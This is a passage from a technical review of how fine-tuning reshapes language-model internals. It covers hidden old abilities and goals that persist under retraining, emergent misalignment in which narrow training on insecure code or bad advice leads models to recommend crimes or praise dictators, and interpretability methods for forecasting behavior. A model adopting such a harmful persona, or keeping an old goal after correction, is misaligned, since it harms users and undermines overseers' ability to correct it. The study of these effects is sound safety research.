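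In the models that Zhu and colleagues examined, the changes had some structure. They were concentrated in certain rows and columns of the weight matrices, forming stripes. These stripes appeared in similar places in five runs with different training data and algorithms. If they marked changed modules, their location should have depended on which function the training altered. When Zhu and colleagues rotated some of the matrices without changing the network's outputs, the overlap disappeared. The pattern therefore depended on the particular way the weights encoded the network's computation.

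Different sets of weights can also support the same learning. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a random 1% of the weights in three language models. On two kinds of task, this matched or exceeded training all the weights, even though the random sets shared almost no weights. Zhang and colleagues found random sets much less effective than sets with high Fisher values, and differences between the models or training settings may explain the different results. Still, if many separate sets can support the same learning, finding the weights that one run changed does not locate the new behavior.

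*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examines models whose weights researchers had edited to change a behavior. Further training sometimes reversed much of the change in behavior but never undid more than 2% of the edit; the old behavior returned through other changes to the weights. By the same reasoning, a goal could stop controlling an agent's behavior while the weights that once produced that behavior stayed almost intact.

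### Circuits before and after training

Circuits are a better guide than weights, since researchers identify them by what they do. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) follows a model with 1.4 billion weights as it learns five mathematical tasks. At each stage, the researchers looked for a circuit containing 5% of the connections between components. On most tasks, these circuits reproduced more than 80% of the full model's performance before and throughout fine-tuning. This suggests that the model already had circuits that fine-tuning could build on, but it doesn't show that those circuits survived, because the researchers searched for a new one at each stage.

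*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compares a language model fine-tuned for cybersecurity with a general model with the same architecture. Both models had to decide whether to block commands in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language. They used much the same route through the network, but the fine-tuned model relied on fewer of the late components along this route and had learned to associate certain PowerShell terms with blocking.

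This evidence comes from one task in one pair of models. But if retraining an agent works the same way, its corrected goal could use the old goal's circuit with different weightings, and later training might shift those weightings back.

### New behavior wrapped around the old

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, trained small transformers to count the a's in a string and then fine-tuned them to count the b's. In some versions, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a. A network could therefore get the right answer by adding 1 to its old count. If f is the old ability, the fine-tuned network computes

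g(f(x)), where g(n) = n + 1.

Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper. Given a string with four a's and two b's, a network with this wrapper answers 5.

After fine-tuning, the networks no longer gave the number of a's when asked. When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, though, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and damaged the new one. Simple classifiers could also read the number of a's from the networks' internal activity. Relearning the old task took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a network that had first learned to count b's. That difference is modest, so the neuron removal is stronger evidence that the old ability survived fine-tuning.

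Language models that write children's stories showed a similar result. After fine-tuning to avoid plot twists, one model included a twist in 12% of its stories. Thirty steps of training on twists raised this to 56%. A model that had never trained on twists also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after the same 30 steps.

Fine-tuning did not always produce a wrapper. A network could change how it processed the string when the learning rate was higher and the two counts had no fixed relation. An old ability seems most likely to survive under the wrapper when it offers a shortcut to the new task.

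The wrapper changes only a small part of the network, as the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis might lead us to expect, but the network still uses the faulty part. Suppose we take a CoinRun agent that runs to the right end of each level and retrain it on levels where the coin is always three steps before the wall. Training could add "stop three steps early" to the old goal. The agent would then collect every coin in these levels while still heading for the wall. Removing the wrapper would bring back the original behavior, much as maze agents trained on a second object kept some of their preference for the first.

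### Fast suppression and slow erosion

A network may eventually lose an ability that fine-tuning has only hidden. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial language in which each symbol has several equivalent forms, somewhat like "big" and "large" in English. They then fine-tuned the networks on text that used only half of these forms.

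The networks soon stopped producing the missing forms. To test whether the networks still understood these forms, Luo and colleagues replaced a form in the input with a missing equivalent and compared the network's internal activity for the two inputs. The swap barely changed the activity, even long after the networks had stopped producing the missing forms, and the networks could still use those forms to predict what came next. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

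The two changes have different causes. Training pushes consistently against producing the missing forms, so the total change grows in proportion to the number of steps. The later decline comes from random noise in the updates, which partly cancels out and grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If η is the learning rate, this gives

time to suppress ∝ 1/η and time to erode ∝ 1/η².

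Cutting the learning rate to a tenth makes suppression take 10 times as long and erosion 100 times as long. Pulling the weights back toward their original values delayed or prevented the erosion. Luo and colleagues saw a similar separation in a network trained on text in two languages and then on only one.

If learned goals follow the same pattern, brief fine-tuning would mask an old goal, and only very long training would remove it.

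*Representational Inertia* (2026) covers thirteen pairs of models, each consisting of a fine-tuned model and the original it came from. The fine-tuned models returned to their earlier behavior when researchers inserted internal activity from the originals.

### Reliance on misleading cues

Covering over is not the only way for an old tendency to persist. Fine-tuning may leave it fully active but give it no occasion to show. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, studied this with image classifiers. They use "mechanism" for the way a network makes its predictions, and they define it by what the network ignores. A network is invariant to a change in the input, such as a new background, if the change does not increase its error. If I(θ) is the set of changes that a network with weights θ is invariant to, two networks have the same mechanisms when

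I(θ₁) = I(θ₂).

This definition depends only on behavior, so two networks can share mechanisms in this sense without having similar circuits.

Lubana and colleagues trained a network on pictures, 60% of which contained a small box whose position indicated the correct label. They then fine-tuned it on 2,500 pictures without boxes. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning at a low learning rate with a method they designed to remove the reliance on boxes. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

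| Test pictures | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position that matches the label | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Box in the matching position, unrelated picture | 90.1% | 8.8% |

The two networks perform equally well on pictures without boxes, but when a box is present, the first still gives the answer the box indicates in almost every case, even if the picture shows something else. Relying on the box carries no penalty on pictures without one, just as pursuing a proxy carries no penalty in levels that do not separate it from the goal.

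The new method draws on the geometry of the weights. Lubana and colleagues looked at the networks along a straight line between two sets of weights,

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂,

as t goes from 0 to 1. If the error rises to a peak somewhere along the line, there is a barrier between the two networks. They conjecture that a barrier means the networks use different mechanisms, once we allow for networks that differ only in the order of their neurons. They prove this for a simple network and support it with experiments on larger ones. The converse can fail, so the absence of a barrier does not prove that two networks work the same way.

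Ordinary fine-tuning at low and medium learning rates usually left no barrier between the old network and the new one, and both relied on the box. A high learning rate could create a barrier and end that reliance, but it may also damage useful features. Fine-tuning also changed the mechanism when every original picture had contained a box, because the network had learned nothing else it could use.

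The new method creates a barrier and trains the network to represent pictures of the same class similarly, whether or not they contain a box. It replaced the old mechanism in this experiment, but it needs examples both with and without the misleading cue. To use it to change an agent's goal, we would already have to know which proxy the agent had learned.

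## When narrow training changes behavior broadly

Fine-tuning can leave an old behavior intact beneath a small change, but it can also change behavior far beyond what the training data cover. A language model that learns to give bad answers on one subject may start giving harmful answers on many others. This effect, called emergent misalignment, tests whether a local change inside a network affects behavior only locally.

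### Harmful answers on unrelated subjects

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Afterward, the model sometimes recommended crimes or praised dictators in reply to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

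Researchers usually measure the effect by having a second language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes nonsensical answers.

Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues later built training sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. In one example, a user asks about a savings account for a child's education, and the assistant recommends cryptocurrencies instead. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a small model, each on one of these sets. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice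 in each of three subjects.

| Study | Model | Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% or 6%, depending on the questions |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | Medical advice | 26.8% |
| | | Financial advice | 34.5% |
| | | Sports advice | 27.3% |
| Vetter and colleagues | Four models, 7 to 27 billion weights | Medical, legal or security advice | 16.7% to 35.0% |

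The studies used different questions and thresholds, so their rates are not directly comparable. When Vetter and colleagues trained the same models on good advice about the same subjects, at most 0.42% of answers were misaligned.

Reinforcement learning can produce the effect too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers in a narrow area, and the model became more broadly misaligned as training continued. They suggest that training may draw on a representation of misalignment that the model already has, because a reward carries much less information than a written example.

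Models differ greatly in how susceptible they are. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and tracked eight harmful behaviors, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on questions outside the training subject. They measured each change as

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A behavior that rises from 20% to 60% of answers has a Δ of 0.5. Each model's average Δ ranged from 0.565 to 0.001, with no clear relation to model size. The two newest models changed least, though for one of them the fine-tuning method may have left too much of the network untouched. On the original eight questions, insecure code produced almost no misaligned answers in these models.

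*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as brittle and sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples. Wang and colleagues found that 200 benign examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. The underlying tendency may remain after this training, just as fine-tuning can hide an ability without removing it.

### A tiny change with broad effects

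Many of these experiments used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the weight matrices. The smallest possible addition has rank 1:

W(new) = W + b aᵀ.

Adding the rank-one matrix baᵀ to a layer's weights changes its output for an input x by b(a · x), which always lies along the direction b. In a layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, a and b together contain 10,000 trainable numbers, while the layer's 25 million original weights stay frozen.

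Domingues and colleagues note that earlier researchers produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 addition to the weights. An extremely local change to the weights can therefore affect many behaviors. Since the other weights stay frozen, the broad effect must depend on how the rest of the network already uses the changed layer's output.

### A direction that several models share

A transformer represents what it has read as long lists of numbers, one for each position in the text at each layer. These numbers are its activations, and a direction is a particular pattern of change in them. Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for a direction associated with misalignment by comparing a model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. For N pairs of answers, Haseeb and Tahir calculate it as

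v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ misaligned − hᵢ aligned),

where hᵢ is the average activation over the words of one answer.

Soligo and colleagues repeated the procedure on separately trained models and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Most of the similarities were above 0.8, according to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. An experimenter can suppress a direction by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it,

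h − (h · u)u,

where u is v scaled to a length of 1. Soligo and colleagues found that a direction from one model could suppress misaligned behavior in another.

Nadaf looked for structure shared across subjects in a 14-billion-weight model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with instructions describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, differences in the activations reflected how the speaker was described. Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference for each of four subjects, including code. The average overlap between subjects was 0.513, compared with about 0.0008 for random sets of directions.

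Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

Removing these directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so they matter more for forming the behavior than for producing it once training is done. Removing them during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and its score for following the harmful training data fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the ability to portray any bad character, rather than something specific to misalignment.

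Preventing the weights from changing along the same directions during training had no effect on misalignment (26.6% compared with 26.7%). The component of the final weight update along these directions made up only 0.3% of the update's total size, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment. The common structure is therefore visible in the activations but hard to locate in the weight changes, just as the sparse updates of reinforcement learning do not identify a module.

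### Features that resemble characters

Wang and colleagues divided GPT-4o's activations into about 2.1 million features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation using only a few features. They ranked the features by how much fine-tuning on bad advice had strengthened them, then strengthened the top-ranked ones in the original model, one at a time. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

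Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open models. In one model, strengthening a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, a higher rate than in any of their fine-tuned models. In another, weakening one feature reduced misalignment to about 1%. But more than one feature could produce misaligned answers. The three strongest features in that second model each produced a different kind of answer to the same question: demands for worship, rigid rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilization.

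The fact that a feature could cause misalignment also did not show that fine-tuning had used it. In two of the models, weakening the features that induced misalignment most strongly failed to correct the fine-tuned versions across all three subjects. Testing whether a fine-tuned model depends on a feature requires weakening it, because strengthening it tests only whether it is sufficient to produce the behavior.

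### Shared attention heads

Models that share a direction in their activations could still compute it with different components. In October 2026, Haseeb and Tahir tested whether their medical, financial and sports models relied on the same attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text.

They traced each head's contribution in four steps:

1. They found the misalignment direction in each fine-tuned model at layer 23, where all three models had shifted strongly toward it.
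2. They ran the original model and the fine-tuned model on the same question.
3. They replaced the output of one head in the original model with the output of the same head in the fine-tuned model.
4. They measured how far this replacement moved the original model's activations at layer 23 toward the misalignment direction.

Each model had 368 heads to test. Three of the top five were the same in all three models, whereas three random sets of five would almost never have a head in common. Each pair of models also shared seven of their top ten heads.

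To test whether these heads affect behavior, the researchers replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the original model's outputs for the same heads. They compared the results with those from replacing random sets of heads in the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
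| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. The five heads accounted for about 41% of the misalignment in the medical model and about three quarters in the financial and sports models. In the reverse test, inserting all five heads into the original model reproduced about 22% of the medical model's shift toward the misalignment direction and about half of the shift in the other two. These are large effects for so few heads, but much of the change lies outside them, especially in the medical model.

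Haseeb and Tahir then moved the outputs of the three shared heads between fine-tuned models. They measured S, the model's preference for a fixed misaligned answer over an aligned one, and calculated

(S with another model's heads − S with the original heads) / (S with its own heads − S with the original heads).

A value of 1 means that heads from the other model have the same effect as a model's own heads. The averages for the six combinations ranged from 0.59 to 1.19, so the heads were partly interchangeable.

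The replacement and transfer tests used only nine questions, and each of the three models came from a single training run on the same original network. This shared starting point makes shared heads more likely, because a head may already have had a similar role before fine-tuning. Replacing a head's output also captures changes that reached it from earlier layers, so the results do not show that training altered the weights of these heads.

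### Predicting which questions will elicit harm

If fine-tuning uses existing structure, the original model's activations might help predict which questions will later elicit harmful answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested this on two 32-billion-weight models in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (June 2026). They recorded the activations for each question, fine-tuned the models on risky financial advice or insecure code, and then scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 (totally harmful) to 100 (totally harmless).

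To predict these scores, they measured the strength of each question's activations a along 150 random directions dⱼ and fitted

predicted score = c₀ + Σ cⱼ(a · dⱼ)².

The fitting method favors solutions with many zero coefficients cⱼ. The formula explained 22% to 52% of the variation in scores on questions not used to fit it, depending on the model, data and activations. In the best case, the typical error was 16.4 points, compared with 24.1 for always predicting the average. Activations from before the models were trained to follow instructions worked about as well.

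The formula does have predictive power, but it can't forecast what a new training run will do, because Zhang and colleagues needed the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions to fit it. The activations may also partly reflect how easily any model could answer a question harmfully. Their experiments on this point covered three combinations of model, training data and test questions, all with Qwen models.

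### An explanation based on similar data

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data and needs no general "evil persona" to explain it. They predict that questions will elicit more harmful answers if the original model represents them similarly to the training prompts. For a question with activation q and training prompts with average activation m, they measure distance as

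1 − cos(q, m).

Researchers fine-tuned models from several families and tested them on 822 real user prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, answers were less harmful on prompts farther from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

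The correlation overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, and reported the layer with the best result. In the advice data sets, closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to say something harmful. Open-endedness could therefore explain the correlation in those data sets, but not in the insecure-code data, where it was not strongly related to distance.

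Stronger support comes from changing the format of the training data while keeping its content. For example, a question about favorite music became a request for a function that returns the answer as text. Across several models and data sets, the code version caused 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice version. Most test questions were conversational, as the advice data was, so that data had a broader effect on the answers.

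Format also affected the shared direction. The directions from models trained on medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from models trained on medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical-advice direction from a model trained on medical advice reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead increased them to 15.28%.

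These results rule out a single measured direction as a universal switch, but not a shared part. A direction calculated from whole answers can include their style and content as well as their harmfulness, so it may be misleading when the model writes code. Nadaf's directions came from identical answers, and the code directions overlapped strongly with those for other subjects.

Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with instructing a model to be evil. On average, distance predicted harmful answers after fine-tuning but not after the instruction. But in one of the four models, the correlation was nearly the same in both cases, about −0.65 after fine-tuning and −0.66 after the instruction.

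Zhang and colleagues found separate evidence that similarity matters. The more a test question's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning changed them. In a middle layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how well the training prompts' changes could reproduce the test question's change, compared with about 3% for random directions. In the final layer, the overlap explained only about 26%.

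Similarity to the training data and a shared component could both contribute. Similarity might determine how strongly a question activates a common harmful tendency, but similarity alone doesn't show which components produce the answer.

### One shared part or a distributed change

A modular network can still fail broadly. If it reuses one part to choose what kind of speaker to imitate, changing that part could affect its answers about medicine, money and politics at once. The part would resemble the selector in the imagined CoinRun agent, except that many skills would depend on its output. On this reading, training on bad advice changes the model's estimate of who is speaking. This reading would also explain why presenting insecure code as course material made a difference, because the speaker then has a harmless reason to write it.

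On the other reading, training changes many components that each affect some unrelated behavior, and their combined effect looks like a change of character even though no single component controls it. Nadaf favors a shared representation of the speaker, but some of the evidence is mixed. In Nadaf's training runs, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while models trained on the same code presented as educational did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. These runs did not reproduce, at this scale, the difference that Betley and colleagues found.

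Domingues and colleagues found that a single statistical component explained 77.5% of the variation in the eight harmful behaviors, after they removed the average differences between data sets. Models that changed more in one behavior therefore usually changed more in the others. This could come from a shared internal part, but it could also be that some models are easier to change in every respect.

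If one part controlled everything in the simplest way, each change would be

Δ(data set, behavior) = strength(data set) × sensitivity(behavior).

If a shared part of a model produced all its misaligned behaviors, a data set that caused half as much deception as another would also cause half as much discrimination. Domingues and colleagues found more varied patterns. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behavior, so we cannot tell from a single misalignment score which behaviors have changed. The result does not rule out a shared part within each model, because many pairs compared different original models, whose sensitivities may differ.

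Interventions could distinguish the two readings more directly.

| Test | One shared part | Distributed change |
|---|---|---|
| Disable components found with one data set in models trained on other data, including code | All the harmful behaviors decline in every model | Only some behaviors or models improve |
| Disable more and more components, starting with the most influential | Misalignment soon falls close to zero | Misalignment declines gradually |
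| Test mathematics and the ability to play a villain on request | These abilities mostly survive | Damage to other abilities increases as misalignment falls |

The first test should use components identified before harmful fine-tuning, so that differences in training data format cannot distort the search for them. Its random comparisons should remove as much of the network's activity as removing the chosen components does. Nadaf's random comparison matched the number of directions but not the amount of activity, so general disruption could explain part of the difference.

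## Forecasting behavior on new inputs from internal structure

If internal structure determines which behaviors survive a shift, someone who inspects a network should be able to forecast its behavior on new inputs. Researchers who study network internals usually test forecasts of what will happen when they remove or edit a component instead. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting failures to generalize a significant challenge for current methods.

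A forecast can be about whether an answer will be correct, which of several rules a network will follow, or which goal it will pursue. Forecasting goal misgeneralization requires predicting the goal, but direct tests so far have covered only correctness and rules.

### Two rules that agree in training

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses true or false. Two rules fit the training data equally well. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols of a string of length n. The counting rule accepts the string if

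o(n) = c(n).

The nesting rule also requires that closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones along the way:

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The test strings satisfied only the counting rule, so a network's answers showed which rule it had learned.

| String | Used in | Counting rule | Nesting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (())() | Training | True | True |
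|))() | Training | False | False |
|)(() | Test | True | False |

The networks had one to three layers and differed in number of attention heads, random seed, and strength of weight decay. Each labeled at least 99% of new strings of the training type correctly. On the test strings, 66 networks followed the counting rule every time, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Although a classifier has no goal, the training data here are ambiguous in the same way as CoinRun's.

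### Reading the rule from attention

To look for signs of the nesting rule, the researchers recorded how much attention each head paid to each parenthesis when the network reached the end of a string. A position is a violation if more parentheses have closed than opened by that point. In the string ))(), all four positions are violations.

Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if, in at least 80% of the relevant training-type strings, a single threshold separated its attention to violations from its attention to other positions. For example, a head might give a weight of 0.05 to each of the first two positions in `()))()` and 0.225 to each of the last four.

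One-layer networks had no hierarchical heads and never learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labeled most test strings by the nesting rule. About a third of the deeper networks that did so had no hierarchical head.

The team then tested forecasts on held-out networks using AUC-ROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen nesting network receives a higher score than a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the table, "settings" means depth, number of heads and weight decay.

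| Basis of the forecast | AUC-ROC, familiar settings | AUC-ROC, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Evidence from a network's internal structure was unnecessary when the forecaster had already seen other networks with the same depth and weight decay. When that combination was new, the settings were almost useless for forecasting, but the internal evidence still helped.

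The attention statistics included the amount of attention on the last tenth of a string and the size of the largest weight. They predicted behavior slightly better than the hierarchical heads did, although none of them measured nesting. A forecaster can therefore succeed without understanding what the heads do, but needs a sample of other networks whose behavior under the shift is known.

### Networks that differ only in their seeds

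A second experiment removed the differences in settings. It used 79 transformers, each with about 19 million weights, that had learned to turn English statements into questions. For example, "The cat will chase the dog that can swim" becomes "Will the cat chase the dog that can swim?" A network can form this question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. The two rules give different results for "The cat that can swim will sleep," which the first rule turns into "Can the cat that swim will sleep?"

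The networks differed essentially only in their random seeds, yet they followed different rules on sentences of the second type. Li and colleagues searched the first three layers for heads that consistently attended to the main clause's auxiliary verb in training-type sentences. They found at least one in 59 of the 79 networks.

Judging by the published accuracy figures, about 45 of these 59 networks (76%) mostly moved the correct verb in the new sentences, compared with about 8 of the other 20 (40%). The AUC-ROC was 0.76, so the heads were useful but far from perfect predictors of this behavior.

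This result supports the idea that inspecting agents could reveal goals that depend on chance, such as whether an agent trained to reach a yellow line prefers red or green.

### Predicting a rule while suppressing it

A part can help forecast a behavior without producing it. Li and colleagues tested this in the parenthesis networks by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly, then measuring how the labels changed. They distinguished two kinds of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only when the string's final position is a violation, and otherwise attend more to positions that are not violations.

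Networks with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less after the ablation, as expected if those heads help apply it. Networks with sign-matching heads followed it more, so those heads were interfering with the rule, even though their presence was an equally good predictor that a network would follow it.

This contrast appears when the heads are sorted by their behavior on the test strings, which a forecaster would not have. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on training-type strings became violation-detecting on test strings. When the heads were sorted by their behavior on training-type strings, ablating either kind tended to weaken the nesting rule. In the question experiment, ablating the predictive heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point.

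An ablation's effect on familiar data was also a poor guide to its effect on new data. Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on strings like those in training by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the test strings. Across networks, the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may have backup circuits that compensate for the ablation on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones.

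When researchers measure modularity, they usually ablate parts of a model on familiar inputs. Two parts that look independent on those inputs may depend on each other after a distribution shift.

### A leftover rule

Eighteen networks followed neither rule on the test strings. They answered "true" if the first symbol was an opening parenthesis and "false" otherwise. In training, this shortcut would have been right for every true string but only half of the false ones, or 75% overall. Since these networks scored at least 99% on strings like those in training, they were not using the shortcut on those strings.

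Li and colleagues propose that the shortcut comes from a circuit that formed early in training and that the networks later learned to suppress only on inputs like those in the training data. Two observations support this. Many one-layer networks had the shortcut's characteristic test score at intermediate stages of training. All 18 networks that kept the shortcut had one layer and were trained without weight decay, and weight decay tends to remove unused circuits. But the researchers inferred the circuit from the networks' behavior and did not locate it.

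If they are right, a forecaster who lists only the parts that affect a network's answers during training could miss the part that takes over after a shift. Fine-tuned networks pose a similar problem when an old ability persists under a small wrapper.

### Counterfactual simulation

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) forecast whether a language model's answer will be correct, working mainly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model still computes a known intermediate step when given an unfamiliar input.

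In one task, the model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Ben were working at the school. Ben decided to give a book to" and has to supply the name that appears only once. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers start with a known description of how models solve the task. The model works out whether the answer is the first or second name, then outputs the name in that position.
2. They find the directions in the model's activations that carry this position. For this task, they used 256 directions at the place where the repeated name appears for the second time.
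3. They collect sentences that the model completes correctly. One might mention Carla and Dev and then repeat Carla, so that the answer is Dev, the second name.
4. They run the model on the new sentence about Anna and Ben and copy its activity along the chosen directions into a run on the sentence about Carla and Dev. Anna is the first name in her sentence, so the model should now answer "Carla" instead of "Dev".
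5. They repeat this with many known sentences and calculate how often the model gives the expected answer.

If the rows of Q are the chosen directions, the mixed activity in step 4 is

h(mixed) = (I − QᵀQ) h(known) + QᵀQ h(new).

The first term keeps everything in the known sentence's activity except the part along the chosen directions, and the second supplies that part from the new sentence. With k known sentences, the score is

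(1/k) Σ 1[answer after copying = expected answer].

If copying produces the expected answer in 9 of 10 sentences, the score is 0.9, and the model's answer to the new sentence is probably correct. A low score suggests the new sentence has disrupted the calculation of the position.

Researchers can take the expected position from the new sentence or from the model's answer to it. Working it out from the sentence requires a task whose solution they can calculate. If they take it from the answer, a model that calculates the wrong position and uses it consistently would pass the check.

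### Five tasks and ten shifts

Huang and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, with two shifts for each. All ten shifts made the model less accurate.

| Task | Usual accuracy | First shift | Second shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person mentioned once | 98% | Chinese names: 83% | Reworded question: 71% |
| Say whether a price is within a range | 96% | Different currency symbol: 91% | Typing errors: 80% |
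| Name the country a city is in | 90% | Different language: 86% | Different worked examples: 78% |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 65% | Different option labels: 60% | Misleading extra option: 55% |
| Avoid revealing knowledge of Harry Potter | 97% | Longer passages: 96% | Reworded question: 92% |

Under the shifts in this study, counterfactual simulation raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods and performed best in eight of the ten cases. AUC-ROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The earlier methods used the model's confidence in its answer, or classifiers trained to recognize correct answers from activations chosen without regard to what they do.

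Counterfactual simulation had the greatest advantage when the model's accuracy was low. In one series of tests on the city task, the researchers changed the country in the worked examples. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and both a confidence score and counterfactual simulation had an AUC-ROC of about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%. The confidence score's AUC-ROC fell to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation's stayed at 0.93.

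Counterfactual simulation stood out less on familiar inputs. On the price task, its AUC-ROC was 0.907, compared with 0.955 for a classifier trained on activity at the end of the prompt. Many internal features are associated with correct answers on familiar data, but fewer keep that association after a shift. The features that kept it tended to be those the model used to solve the task.

That finding seems to conflict with the result for sign-matching heads, which were predictive despite interfering with the rule they predicted, but the two studies make different comparisons. Huang and colleagues compare answers from a single model, where a broken step should lead to errors. Li and colleagues compare separately trained networks, where a head can indicate which rule a network learned even if the head is a by-product of learning it.

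Counterfactual simulation would be little help in predicting failures caused by a proxy goal. The shifts in these tests left the correct procedure unchanged, so a model that kept using its normal procedure would usually be right. A CoinRun agent with a "right end" selector also keeps using its normal procedure when the coin moves. Its target still controls its movements, so researchers would find the mechanism intact and wrongly forecast success. To forecast the failure, they would first have to know that the selector responds to the wall and not the coin.

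### Using the same circuit across subtasks

A broader approach is to ask how consistently a model solves different versions of a task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, measures the importance of each connection e between a model's components as

c(e) = average of [loss without e − loss with e],

where the loss measures the model's error. Sun then ranks the connections by importance on each subtask and calculates the correlation between the rankings. If two subtasks rank four connections 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 3, 4, the rank correlation is 0.8. A model's circuits are stable to degree ε if the average correlation between subtasks exceeds ε for every division of the task under consideration.

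Sun's first case study tested a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on addition. Each number had one to eight digits, and each of the 64 pairs of lengths was a subtask. Sun grouped subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 and got five families. Problems with a longer first number mostly fell into a different family from problems with a longer second number, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum. The model's accuracy also differed between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

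The second case study tested a model with 1.5 billion weights on logical expressions. Adding parentheses to an expression such as "not not True" doesn't change its value, but the model used noticeably different circuits when parentheses were present, and its performance fell by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the value. The model again used different circuits, but its performance stayed about the same. Unstable circuits are therefore a warning sign only for subtasks that should have the same solution.

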